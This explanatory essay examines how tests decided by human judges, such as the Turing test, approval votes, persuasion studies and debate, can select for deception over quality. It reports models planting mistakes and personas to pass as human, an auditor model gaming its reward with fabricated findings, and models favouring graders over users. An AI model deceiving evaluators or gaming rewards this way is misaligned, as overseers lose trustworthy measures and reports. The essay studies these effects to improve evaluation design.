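# What Evaluations That Reward Fooling a Human Judge Select For

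## Four kinds of test that a human judge decides

Some tests of artificial intelligence score a machine on what it leads a person to believe, such as that it is human or that its answer is right. The best known is the imitation game, usually called the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a machine, and has to work out which is which. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks a player to add 34957 and 70764. The player waits about 30 seconds and replies 105621 instead of the correct answer, 105721.

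If a machine is playing, the wait and the wrong digit both help it. A computer can do this addition instantly and correctly, so an interrogator who checks the sum on paper will probably attribute the error to a person. Turing never says who is answering, and readers have interpreted the error differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* treats it as deliberate, a small joke for alert readers. Noever and Ciolino (2022), in *The Turing Deception*, put the same question to ChatGPT, got 105721, and called Turing's printed figure the human answer. The dispute matters little here, because Turing describes the tactic explicitly later in the paper. Critics expected a machine's accuracy at arithmetic to give it away, and he replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". So if two machines are equally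 good at arithmetic, the one that gives a wrong answer can score higher.

The interrogator in this example is the judge, the person whose verdict produces the score. In some tests the judge is a model. The experimenter computes a judged score from such verdicts, not from a check against the facts. Ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenter knows and hides from the judge. In an imitation game, it is which player is the machine. The target quality is whatever the test is meant to measure. Turing proposed his game to replace the question of whether machines can think, so his target quality was something like intelligence, which presumably includes getting sums right.

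### What the judge sees and decides

In an imitation game the judge talks with the players. Turing first described it with a man and a woman who answer under the labels X and Y. The man tries to make the judge misidentify them, and the woman tries to help the judge. A machine then takes the man's part. The judge sees only text and may ask about anything but cannot demand a practical demonstration, so the players can brag about their strength or charm without proving it. Turing's standard of success was whether the judge goes wrong as often with the machine as with the man. He also predicted that in some fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. That figure is often quoted, but it was never the criterion, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*. Experimenters now usually set a language model against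 a real person and count how often judges pick the model as the human. The two players are indistinguishable when judges do no better than guessing. In one experiment, judges picked the model more often than not, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

A rating test requires less of the judge, who need not talk to anyone. To rate human-likeness, *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) places two finished conversations side by side, highlights one speaker in each, and requires the judge to choose which of the two sounds more human. A system succeeds when it wins more of these pairs than chance would explain. Both highlighted speakers may be machines, in which case there is no correct answer and the judge is only comparing how they sound. Because the wording of the question matters, Li and colleagues tried several versions and kept those on which judges agreed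 most. They caution that judges can agree with one another without answering the question the researcher had in mind.

Approval ratings have much the same form, but the judge answers a question about preference instead of humanness. Arena's *How It Works* describes a public website where a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and combines the votes into a public ranking. A vote on replies about a drug dosage counts the same whether or not the visitor knows the right dosage.

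In a persuasion study, the verdict is the judge's own opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked adults in the UK to rate their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale. The participants then talked for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for a stance the researchers had chosen, and rated their agreement again. The change between the two ratings is the belief shift. Some of it could come from answering the same question twice or from having had time to think, so the researchers also ran a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They measured the model's persuasiveness as the gap between the two groups' average opinions at the end. This measure doesn't account for whether the model's claims were true, which has to be checked separately.

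*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between two advocates as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both debaters see the question, state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, so one debater's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, although a judge can only reward what seems true. The word "success" causes confusion here because it can mean either that a debater won the verdict or that the procedure worked, with the verdict matching the ground truth. To test the procedure, experimenters therefore need a question whose answer they know and the judge does not. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the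 debaters could quote from a text to which the judge had only limited access. Judges gave probabilities instead of just picking an answer, so a judge who had learned nothing from the exchange could say so.

### Measuring, choosing and training

How a judged score affects a system depends on how people use the score. The mildest use is to measure a finished system once and publish the result. If the judges are easy to fool, the published score is too high, which is a real fault, but the test hasn't changed the system.

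A test goes further when it is used to choose among candidates. For *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), researchers had judges compare conversations that chatbots had held with themselves, and used the results to make some of their design choices. They saved the more expensive test, in which people chatted with the bots, for the final stage. Companies do something similar when they try out unreleased models under code names on Arena's website. The organisation, then called LMArena, said this helped companies decide what to release. The choice can also be made within a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had some of their models draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the participant the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

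A candidate's score can be written as S = Q + E, where Q is the target quality and E is the amount by which the judges overrate it. For one system measured once, E is measurement error. But choosing the highest S from many candidates tends to select for high E as well as high Q, and if the candidates hardly differ in Q, E determines nearly the whole outcome. For example, a developer might have ten versions of a chatbot that are right equally often, one of which sounds more confident. If judges mistake confidence for knowledge, that version wins, and the developer ships it believing it is right more often.

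Training on the score changes the candidates themselves. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. Turing sketched this idea in 1950, describing a reward signal that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur and a punishment signal that makes them less likely. When a judge gives the reward, the system drifts towards whatever that judge rewards, including behaviour that none of the developers had thought of.

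Such training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict judges' verdicts and score outputs in their place. Irving and colleagues planned to use one for debate because human time is expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a reward model in the persuasion experiments. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would move, and used it to pick among the 12 drafts rather than as the reward in reinforcement learning. A reward model tends to inherit the judges' blind spots, and it can have others of its own.

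Choosing and training are both forms of selection, which means keeping the systems, prompts or outputs that score best. Turing described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". A teacher who can add will accept only the right answer to a sum, but many other answers can satisfy a teacher who cannot check them. The same score can be used for ranking, choosing and training at once. LMArena told its voters that their preferences, besides feeding the public ranking, had already changed how models are trained and which ones are released, though visitors do not see these uses when they vote.

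### Deception, concealment and honest mistakes

Deception here means behaviour that gives the judge a false belief and is favoured because it does so. The wrong sum counts as deception if the machine produces it because wrong sums pass for human. The definition does not require conscious intent, just as Turing's definitions of reward and punishment, he remarked, presuppose no feelings in the machine. A test designer usually does not need to know whether a system also means to mislead.

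Concealment is withholding or hiding something that would lower the score if the judge saw it. The 30-second pause hides how fast the machine can add. It also suggests a slow human at work, so the two categories overlap. A programming assistant conceals something when it leaves a failed check out of its report and gets a better rating for the omission. So does a debater who has found a damaging passage in the text and steers the argument away from it. The screen between the judge and the players in an imitation game isn't concealment in this sense, because the rules put it there, the judge knows about it, and it hides both players equally.

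Honest errors can look the same as deception in writing. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a mechanical or electrical fault stops the machine from behaving as designed, from errors of conclusion, where the machine works as designed but reaches a false conclusion. For example, a machine that generalises from past cases will sometimes generalise wrongly. Neither kind of error is deception unless it is there because of its effect on a judge.

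This distinction lies behind a disagreement about what Turing wanted. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) rejects the common complaint that the test encourages fooling people. Gonçalves points to a later passage of the 1950 paper, where Turing expects a machine that has learned from experience to show human fallibility naturally, without special coaching. He also cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that they build a result intended beforehand. On this reading, a machine engineered to pass does not qualify for the test. This fairly corrects the picture of Turing as a promoter of tricks, but it is hard to fit with his sentence about deliberate mistakes, which concerns a machine programmed to play the game. Turing seems to have noticed the tension, since he asks the reader to reconcile the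 remark about fallibility with some earlier pages, apparently the ones on mistakes. A judge looking at 105621 would need to know the history of the behaviour to tell whether the mistake was learned or planted, and both earn the same score.

Role-play that everyone involved has agreed to is a separate case. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a game among groups of three people who knew one another. One player questioned the other two by text, and one of those two pretended to be the other. The researchers explained the rules beforehand, collected signed consent, and told everyone the outcome afterwards. They paid the impersonator $10 if the questioner guessed wrong, or the other two players $5 each if the questioner guessed right. The impersonator said untrue things for money, but this was no more deception than bluffing in poker is fraud, because the questioner had agreed to be misled on one point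 for ten minutes at most. If a developer selects the program that is best at such a game and deploys it among strangers who think they are talking to a person, the players' agreement does not cover those strangers.

Testing how well a system can deceive is fine if the result is reported as a measure of deception. Someone has to find out whether a chatbot can pass for a person or change voters' minds, and using human judges is a direct way to do it. Cameron Jones, who ran the experiment that UC San Diego reported, calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models", and on that reading a high score is useful information about a risk. The score becomes a problem when it is used as evidence of something else, as when a company cites a high approval rating to show that its model's answers are correct, or a high rate of passing for human to show that it is intelligent. The problem is worse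 when developers make the score their goal. An arithmetic tutor trained to sound human could learn to give its pupils wrong answers, and developers who tracked only that score would see this as an improvement.

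## How to find out what a judged score selects for

The sum S = Q + E leaves open how much of a score comes from quality, and whether the candidates with the most quality are also the ones that judges overrate. Both things matter once somebody starts keeping winners. A slightly richer model makes them explicit:

S = wQ + (1 − w)C

Q is still the target quality. C is convincingness, meaning everything else about a candidate that sways the judge, such as a confident tone or a lot of plausible detail. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the verdict depends on quality. It depends on the judge and the question as much as on the system. For example, someone who can do sums has a w near 1 when judging arithmetic, but perhaps near 0 when judging a drug dosage. Across candidates, Q and C both follow a standard normal distribution, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above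 average.

### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose w is 0.3 and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 chatbots. If Q and C are independent, the variance of S is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so its standard deviation is about 0.76. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 2.51 by a trait's correlation with the score gives the winner's expected value on that trait. The correlation is 0.39 (0.3/0.76) for quality and 0.92 (0.7/0.76) for convincingness, so on average the winner is about 0.99 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 2.31 in convincingness.

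So judges who respond mostly to the wrong thing can still pick a better chatbot than chance would. Evidence that judges are easy to fool doesn't, by itself, show that choosing by their verdicts makes systems worse. The developer here does miss the rest of the possible gain, since choosing on quality alone would have given 2.51. The winner also sounds better than it is, beating about 99 per cent of candidates on convincingness but about 84 per cent on quality.

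If the two traits instead trade off, with a correlation ρ of −0.6, the variance of S drops to 0.58 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.328, and its standard deviation to 0.57. The covariance between quality and the score is now 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.12, so their correlation is about −0.21. The winner is still 2.28 standard deviations above average in convincingness, but it is about 0.53 below average in quality, so a chatbot picked at random would, on average, be of higher quality.

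The sign of that covariance decides the matter. In general it is w + (1 − w)ρ, and quality declines when this is negative, that is, when

ρ < −w/(1 − w)

The threshold is about −0.43 for w = 0.3 and −0.11 for w = 0.1, so with the smaller weight a slight trade-off is enough to make the winner worse than average. If quality carries half the weight or more, no correlation can do this. The number of candidates doesn't affect the condition, only the size of the result. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner's quality would be 1.28 above average in the independent case and 0.68 below average in the other case.

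Several things could produce a trade-off. A reply has limited room, so a sentence of caveats takes the place of a sentence of confident explanation. Quality itself can look bad to the judge, as when a machine in an imitation game answers 105721 at once and gives itself away. Earlier selection can also produce a trade-off. If a developer has already thrown out the low scorers, any survivor with poor quality must have been very convincing. When the two traits start out independent, keeping the top tenth of candidates at w = 0.3 leaves a correlation of about −0.59 among the survivors. A second round with the same judge would still raise quality a little. The threshold above assumes that both traits vary equally, but the survivors vary less in convincingness than in quality. A second judge who cares even less about quality could lower it.

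### When capability and deception both earn resources

Selection can also run for many generations, with each winner as the starting point for new candidates. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that such competition favours systems that deceive people. One of the paper's reasons is that an agent that will break a rule when nobody would notice has every option a strictly law-abiding agent has, plus some others. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expresses this concern mathematically, with deception as a separate term.

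In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power to give each system's descendants. That amount is the system's fitness, f = f_C + f_D, where f_C comes from genuine capability and f_D from deceiving evaluators. Harris assumes that the two are strongly independent: any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and deceptive systems are as likely as honest ones to design capable successors. Fitness also has an upper limit. Every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants are all copies too, so a lineage cannot lose everything it has gained. Without some condition like this last one, fitness need not rise and can even fall towards zero.

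Under these assumptions, Harris proves that average capability and average deception both approach the highest values that the systems can reach. The possible systems fill a rectangle, with capability along one side and deception along the other, and total fitness peaks at the corner where both are at their maximum. Average total fitness converges to the value at that corner. Because neither trait can exceed its maximum, this can happen only if the averages of both traits converge to their maximums. In the independent case above, the winner was also better than average on both traits, but the long-run result is stronger because average deception approaches its maximum whether deception adds a lot or a little to fitness.

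The most doubtful assumption in Harris's proof is that capability and deception are independent. Capable systems may well be better at deceiving, in which case the two would rise together. Or the two may compete for effort. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide, and each unit adds 0.3 to the score if it goes into capability and 0.7 if it goes into deception. The highest possible score is 7, which comes from putting all ten units into deception. Harris's proof doesn't cover this case, because a trade-off removes the corner of the rectangle where both traits are at their maximum.

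Harris concludes that people should allocate resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgment. Systems could still exploit flaws in the criteria, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular. This is sensible where an objective test exists, but there is none for much of what people want from AI, such as good advice or a fair summary. That is often why developers turned to human judges. Harris's model also leaves out how people respond to what the systems do, so its evaluators never learn to spot a trick.

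### Hide the ground truth from the judge

A designer usually knows neither w nor ρ for a real test and has to find them by experiment. Four checks that build on one another provide most of the information needed.

The experiment should use questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The experimenter needs the answers to mark the judge's verdicts. A judge who also had them would approve right answers and reject wrong ones whatever the system did, so the experiment couldn't measure how convincing the system is. In other respects, the judge should have the same knowledge, time and tools as the people who will rely on the system. For example, a doctor's verdicts on medical answers are weak evidence of how patients would judge them.

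Judges can pick up clues to the answer key in ways that are easy to miss. A judge who sees two systems answer the same question learns something from whether they agree. A judge who hears the correct answer after every trial will probably be sharper by the fiftieth, and so will not represent users who never get such feedback. It is safer to show each judge a question only once and save the feedback for the end. Some judges should also answer without the system's help. If people are right 55 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent of the time after reading the system's answers, the system has made them less accurate, even if they liked it.

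Some judged scores, such as comparisons of two chatbots for human-likeness, have no ground truth to hide. For these, the designer has to add a question with a correct answer, such as whether a chatbot's claims about itself were true.

### Report approval of right and wrong answers separately

An overall approval rate combines how often judges accept right answers with the error-approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as right. A designer wants to keep the two separate. Suppose a system answers 200 questions and gets half of them right, both before and after a round of selection.

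| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that judges approve (of 100) | 80 | 85 |
| Wrong answers that judges approve (of 100) | 40 | 60 |
| Overall approval | 60% | 72.5% |
| Error-approval rate | 40% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 70% | 62.5% |
| Approved answers that are right | 67% | 59% |

Approval has risen by 12.5 points: 2.5 points from five more approvals of right answers, and 10 from 20 more approvals of wrong ones. The system is no more accurate, and anyone who acts on the approved answers is worse off, because a smaller share of them is right. With 100 answers in each group, the increase for wrong answers is nearly three standard errors. The increase for right answers is less than one and could easily be noise, so the experiment clearly establishes only that approval of wrong answers rose.

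When accuracy changes as well, the designer needs to know the system's accuracy (a), the approval rate for right answers (R) and the error-approval rate (F). Overall approval equals aR + (1 − a)F. If accuracy in the example had risen from 50 to 60 per cent while judges approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, approval would have risen from 60 to 64 per cent, entirely because more answers were right.

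The error-approval rate can also rise when a system has become no better at misleading judges. Suppose that, of the 100 wrong answers from before the change, 50 were blatant and judges approved 10 per cent of them, while 50 were subtle and judges approved 70 per cent. The overall rate was then 40 per cent. If an honest improvement corrects 40 of the blatant errors and changes nothing else, judges approve 36 of the remaining 60 wrong answers. They approve fewer errors in total, but the rate rises to 60 per cent. To distinguish this effect from growing persuasiveness, the designer can compare verdicts on the questions that the system got wrong both times and report the number of approved errors alongside the rate.

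### Assign the system the false side

Naturally occurring errors also cluster on hard questions, so a system might get a higher approval rate for its right answers only because those questions were easier for the judge too. To hold the question fixed, the experimenter flips a coin for each one and instructs the system to argue for either the correct answer or a wrong one, with the same length limit and number of turns. Judges do not know which side the system was assigned. In persuasion studies, the corresponding difference between the two sides is called the truth gap.

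The comparison shows fairly directly how much the judge's verdict depends on truth. Suppose judges side with the system 75 per cent of the time when it defends the truth and 65 per cent when it defends a falsehood. After the developer has selected for high scores, the figures are 85 and 83 per cent. The system now wins more often on both sides, but the advantage of being right has shrunk from 10 points to 2. A designer who had looked only at the true side would have seen only a 10-point improvement.

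A model trained to be honest may refuse to argue for a falsehood or do it feebly, and the designer could mistake this for the judge being discerning. The designer should therefore count refusals separately, and it helps to have a person or a less restricted model argue the same side. The comparison also measures what judges would accept from a system told to argue a side. It doesn't show whether the system misleads people without being asked to, and the error-approval rate on its ordinary answers is better evidence about that.

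### Optimize against the judge and track quality

Judges who assess a system's ordinary answers well may do badly with answers picked for their effect on judges. Developers can test for this before release by picking such answers themselves. An easy way is to draw several answers to each question, keep the one that the judge scores highest, and check it against the answer key. Repeating this with 1, 4, 16 and 64 draws per question gives one curve for the score and another for accuracy. Developers who intend to train on the score can take the same measurements at intervals during a trial run.

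A small run may not show what the score selects for in a real system, because quality can change direction as the number of candidates grows. In the simple model, it moves in the same direction for 10 candidates as for 1,000. In a real system, many changes may at first make answers both more accurate and more convincing. Once those run out, the remaining changes may only make answers more convincing, or may do so at the expense of accuracy. Accuracy then rises, flattens and falls while the score keeps rising. Machine-learning researchers call this reward over-optimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

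Judging is the expensive part. Sixty-four answers to each of 200 questions make 12,800 answers to judge, so most developers will use a reward model to pick the best ones. In that case, people should score the selected answers too. If the reward model's score rises but the human score doesn't, the selected answers exploit a flaw in the reward model rather than fooling people. If both scores rise but accuracy doesn't, the answers are fooling people as well.

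Automating the judge does not avoid the problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to investigate other models and report hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the investigation looked, and the other was a pass-or-fail mark on models in which they had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

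A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model held up better, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms from increasing. Including them serves the same purpose as reporting right and wrong answers separately, because an auditor trained only on models with something planted in them is never penalised for a false accusation. When half the training used models with nothing planted in them, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 per cent.

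### Which traits spread in training

Accuracy is not the only thing that can change while a score climbs. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied traits that spread although the reward never asks for them. They compare this to a Soviet experiment in which breeders selected foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats. To describe it they use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that shows in a model's output, such as agreeing with the user, it takes the form

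change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose a model answers confidently half the time and hesitantly the other half, with s equal to 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one. If one training step shifts the split to 60 and 40, ω is 1.2 for a confident answer and 0.8 for a hesitant one. The covariance of s and ω is then 0.1, which equals the 10-percentage-point rise in the share of confident answers.

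Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for changes during training but does not forecast where training will end up. It shows that a trait spreads whenever it is more common in the answers that training makes likelier, whether or not the trait helped to earn the reward. The threshold for declining quality follows the same logic, with quality as the trait and a negative covariance. In a toy simulation with 8,192 possible answers, the researchers varied how strongly an irrelevant trait correlated with quality and how common the trait was at the start. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward was the same throughout. A trait that no answer showed at the start could not spread, however strong the correlation.

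They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a remark that another person had suggested a certain option, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often these hints were right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and trained three copies of the model at each level. Afterwards they gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints and changed the hint to see whether the answer changed with it. One of the three copies trained with hints that were right half the time followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75 per cent and two of three at 90. Wrong hints had almost no effect on copies trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no hints. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than a random guess, which is presumably why some copies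 learned to follow hints before they had learned to do the arithmetic.

That reward came from checking answers against the key, with no judge involved, and some of the models still learned to defer to a mistaken person. Harris's objective criteria can therefore remove the advantage of fooling an evaluator, but they don't stop other traits that happen to accompany success from spreading. Deference that spreads this way is not deception, because training did not favour it for misleading anyone, but the model still confirms the user's mistake.

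Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research address the same subject in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), using a more detailed framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can act on the cause.

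The framework predicts that if developers spread the same amount of computing over more varied tasks, training should favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader wants and supplying it helps on every task, unlike a habit of citing case law, which helps only with legal questions. *Physics of RL*, an online post, draws a similar hypothesis from a toy model. It proposes that reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the tasks are diverse enough, and that the rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be.

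When a person's verdict determines the reward, seeking reward means seeking that person's approval. A developer might mix many judged tasks, hoping that the quirks of each will cancel out. If the prediction is right, the mixture could instead strengthen approval-seeking, the one strategy that earns reward in all of them.

Evidence from trained models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run, taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that such training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, though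 one null result on a different model doesn't overturn the original finding. A developer can look for reward-seeking by repeating the four checks on a kind of task that was left out of training. A general skill at pleasing judges should carry over to the new task, while a habit that suits only one task should fail.

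## What a machine has to do to win an imitation game

People have entered machines in imitation games for decades, so there is a long record of what wins. Turing assumed that the machine would try to give the answers a man would naturally give. He raised the possibility that the best strategy might be something other than imitating a person, but he doubted that it would matter much and chose not to go into the theory of the game. His assumption has not held up well in later contests.

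### Chatbots with an excuse

ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looks for patterns in what a person types and fills in a ready-made reply. Its best-known script plays a psychotherapist, who can turn almost any remark into another question without seeming ignorant. People attributed human qualities to this simple program, a tendency that researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Another early program, PARRY, played a patient with schizophrenia (Jones and Bergen, 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*), a role that suits odd replies.

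Weizenbaum asked in the title of a 1962 article how to make a computer appear intelligent, and he later called his ELIZA experiment a striking form of Turing's test. Gonçalves regards this as a takeover of the test. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to pass for a person in conversation, whereas Weizenbaum wanted to know how little it took to mislead people. Turing already knew that it might not take much, since he had remarked in a 1948 report that playing chess against a machine felt like playing against something alive.

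The entrepreneur Hugh Loebner turned the game into an annual competition in the early 1990s. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests. *The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2017) lists some of the tricks that entrants used. Programs changed the subject when a question was hard. They behaved whimsically, so that an abrupt jump in the conversation looked like a quirk of character. Some posed as non-native speakers so that judges might excuse their mistakes. Each trick hides a weakness that the programmer then doesn't have to fix. No program ever won the grand prize, which Loebner had reserved for one that passed robustly, and the competition ended in 2020.

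In 1995 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged Loebner to abandon what he called an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". That year Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk titled *The Turing Test Considered Harmful*. Jones and Bergen cite them for the argument that engineers test planes by how well they fly, not by comparing them to birds. They also cite a statistical objection, that a machine passes when judges find no difference between it and a person, but judges may find none only because nobody looked hard enough.

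In June 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It presented itself as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for limited knowledge and imperfect English. After five-minute conversations, about a third of the judges believed it was human. Walsh reproduces one conversation in which the judge took the chatbot for a person despite its evasive replies. When the judge asks whether the boy's guinea pig is male or female, the chatbot suggests asking the guinea pig, and when the judge brings up the weather, it complains that such talk is a waste of time.

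The organisers counted 30 per cent as a pass, a figure that comes from Turing's 70 per cent forecast. This is a very low pass mark, because a machine can pass even when judges are right more than twice as often as they are wrong.

### Forty-five entrants competing for games

Language models did much better when given a character that excuses ignorance, even though they can talk about almost anything and so shouldn't need one. For their 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen created 45 entrants by combining GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with different prompts and settings. Volunteers, mostly from social media, chatted for up to five minutes with either an entrant or another person, then said which they thought it was. The analysis covered 4,730 games. GPT-4 entrants passed as human in 6 per cent of games with the worst prompt and 50 per cent with the best, compared with 66 per cent for real people.

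The software gave more games to entrants with better records. It tallied each entrant's wins and losses, weighted by the judges' confidence. Before each game it drew a random number for every entrant from a distribution that depended on its tally, and the entrant with the highest number played. The best entrant, code-named Dragon, played 855 games, while the weakest GPT-3.5 entrant played 21. Jones and Bergen also added new entrants as the experiment went on. Dragon was a light edit of an earlier prompt that had won 39 per cent of its games, and the main change was an instruction to be less informal. Similar edits to other prompts did not help. The researchers often could not tell why one prompt worked better than another, but they could find the best one from the judges' verdicts alone.

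Three pairs of entrants differed only in how many spelling and grammar mistakes their prompts requested. In each pair, the entrant told to make more mistakes won more often: 24 per cent against 20, 39 against 12, and 50 against 35. The smallest gap could easily be chance, and the 12 per cent comes from only 16 games. The software also rarely gave another game to an entrant that started badly, so some of the low figures may reflect early bad luck that more games would have evened out. Still, all three comparisons agree with what Turing had said about deliberate mistakes, though he was writing about arithmetic rather than spelling.

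The experimenters also hid the machines' speed. The software delayed each reply by one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character and a small random amount, so a 50-character reply took at least 16 seconds. Some judges gave slowness as a reason for thinking their partner was human, about equally often for people and for machines. The delay is the same kind of concealment as the 30-second pause in Turing's example.

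### A person and a machine side by side

A judge with a single partner has to compare that partner with an imagined person, and may wrongly assume that nearly all partners are machines or that nearly all are human. Turing's three-party game removes both problems, because the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and knows there is one of each. This version is probably harder for the machine. In earlier three-party tests, judges caught older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

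Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, set up this version with 126 undergraduates from UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They posted a preprint in 2025 and published the study in *PNAS* in May 2026. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, one of the two players the judge questioned. The judge had five minutes and saw the two conversations on a split screen. Afterwards the judge said which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. As in 2023, the software delayed the machines' messages in proportion to their length. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

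Some models received a persona prompt telling them to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received a plain prompt. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
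| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona mattered more than the model. It added 37 points to GPT-4.5's result, while with the plain prompt GPT-4.5 was only 15 points ahead of the older GPT-4o and not significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4.5 has the same knowledge and reasoning ability whichever prompt it gets, so if intelligence is the target quality, the persona changed only C in the formula S = wQ + (1 − w)C, not Q. A better model does seem to help when it has a persona to play. GPT-4.5 did 17 points better than LLaMa with the persona, but slightly worse with the plain prompt.

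The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay for taking part. Bergen suggested to UC San Diego that, even with this goal and background, the models lacked the ability to work out what would make them seem human.

That information came from judges. In a pilot study, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven language models, and they took the persona and the two models that did best into the main experiment of 1,023 games. This was a small but complete case of selection on a judged score, because the persona was kept for convincing judges, and no one had to ask what its slang and shyness had to do with intelligence.

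The 73 per cent is a fair estimate of how well the chosen combination does, because it comes from new games and so doesn't include any luck the persona had in the pilot. But it is a poor estimate of how well a language model does when nobody has searched for a winning persona. Wellyanto and colleagues make a similar point when they call the effect strongly prompt-dependent.

A machine could also reach 50 per cent because judges aren't paying attention, which is a version of the problem Hayes and Ford raised. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Judges picked the person over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so most of them were trying and could spot a weak machine. Inattention is hardly a concern for GPT-4.5 with the persona, since random guessing doesn't produce 73 per cent. The evidence for LLaMa is less firm. Its 45 per cent among undergraduates comes from 108 games, with a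 margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so those undergraduates could have been right anywhere from 45 to 64 per cent of the time.

ELIZA's results also show that the 30 per cent pass mark used in the 2014 contest was low. Among Prolific participants, the 1960s program reached 27 per cent.

### Fifteen minutes, and other formats

The median conversation in these games had eight messages, enough for about four questions to each witness. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific participants, who played 396 games and could not end them early. They gave the persona to GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59.3 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 55.6 per cent and ELIZA in 16.8 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the real people was only marginally significant, but the judges still could not reliably identify it as the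 machine, even with nearly three times as many messages.

The extra time may have helped the judges a little. LLaMa's rate was 9 points lower than in the five-minute games on Prolific, and ELIZA's was 11 points lower. Neither drop is conclusive by itself, and the later participants may have differed in other ways, but both are in the expected direction. GPT-5's 59 per cent can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 76 per cent in the same way, because both the model and the time limit changed.

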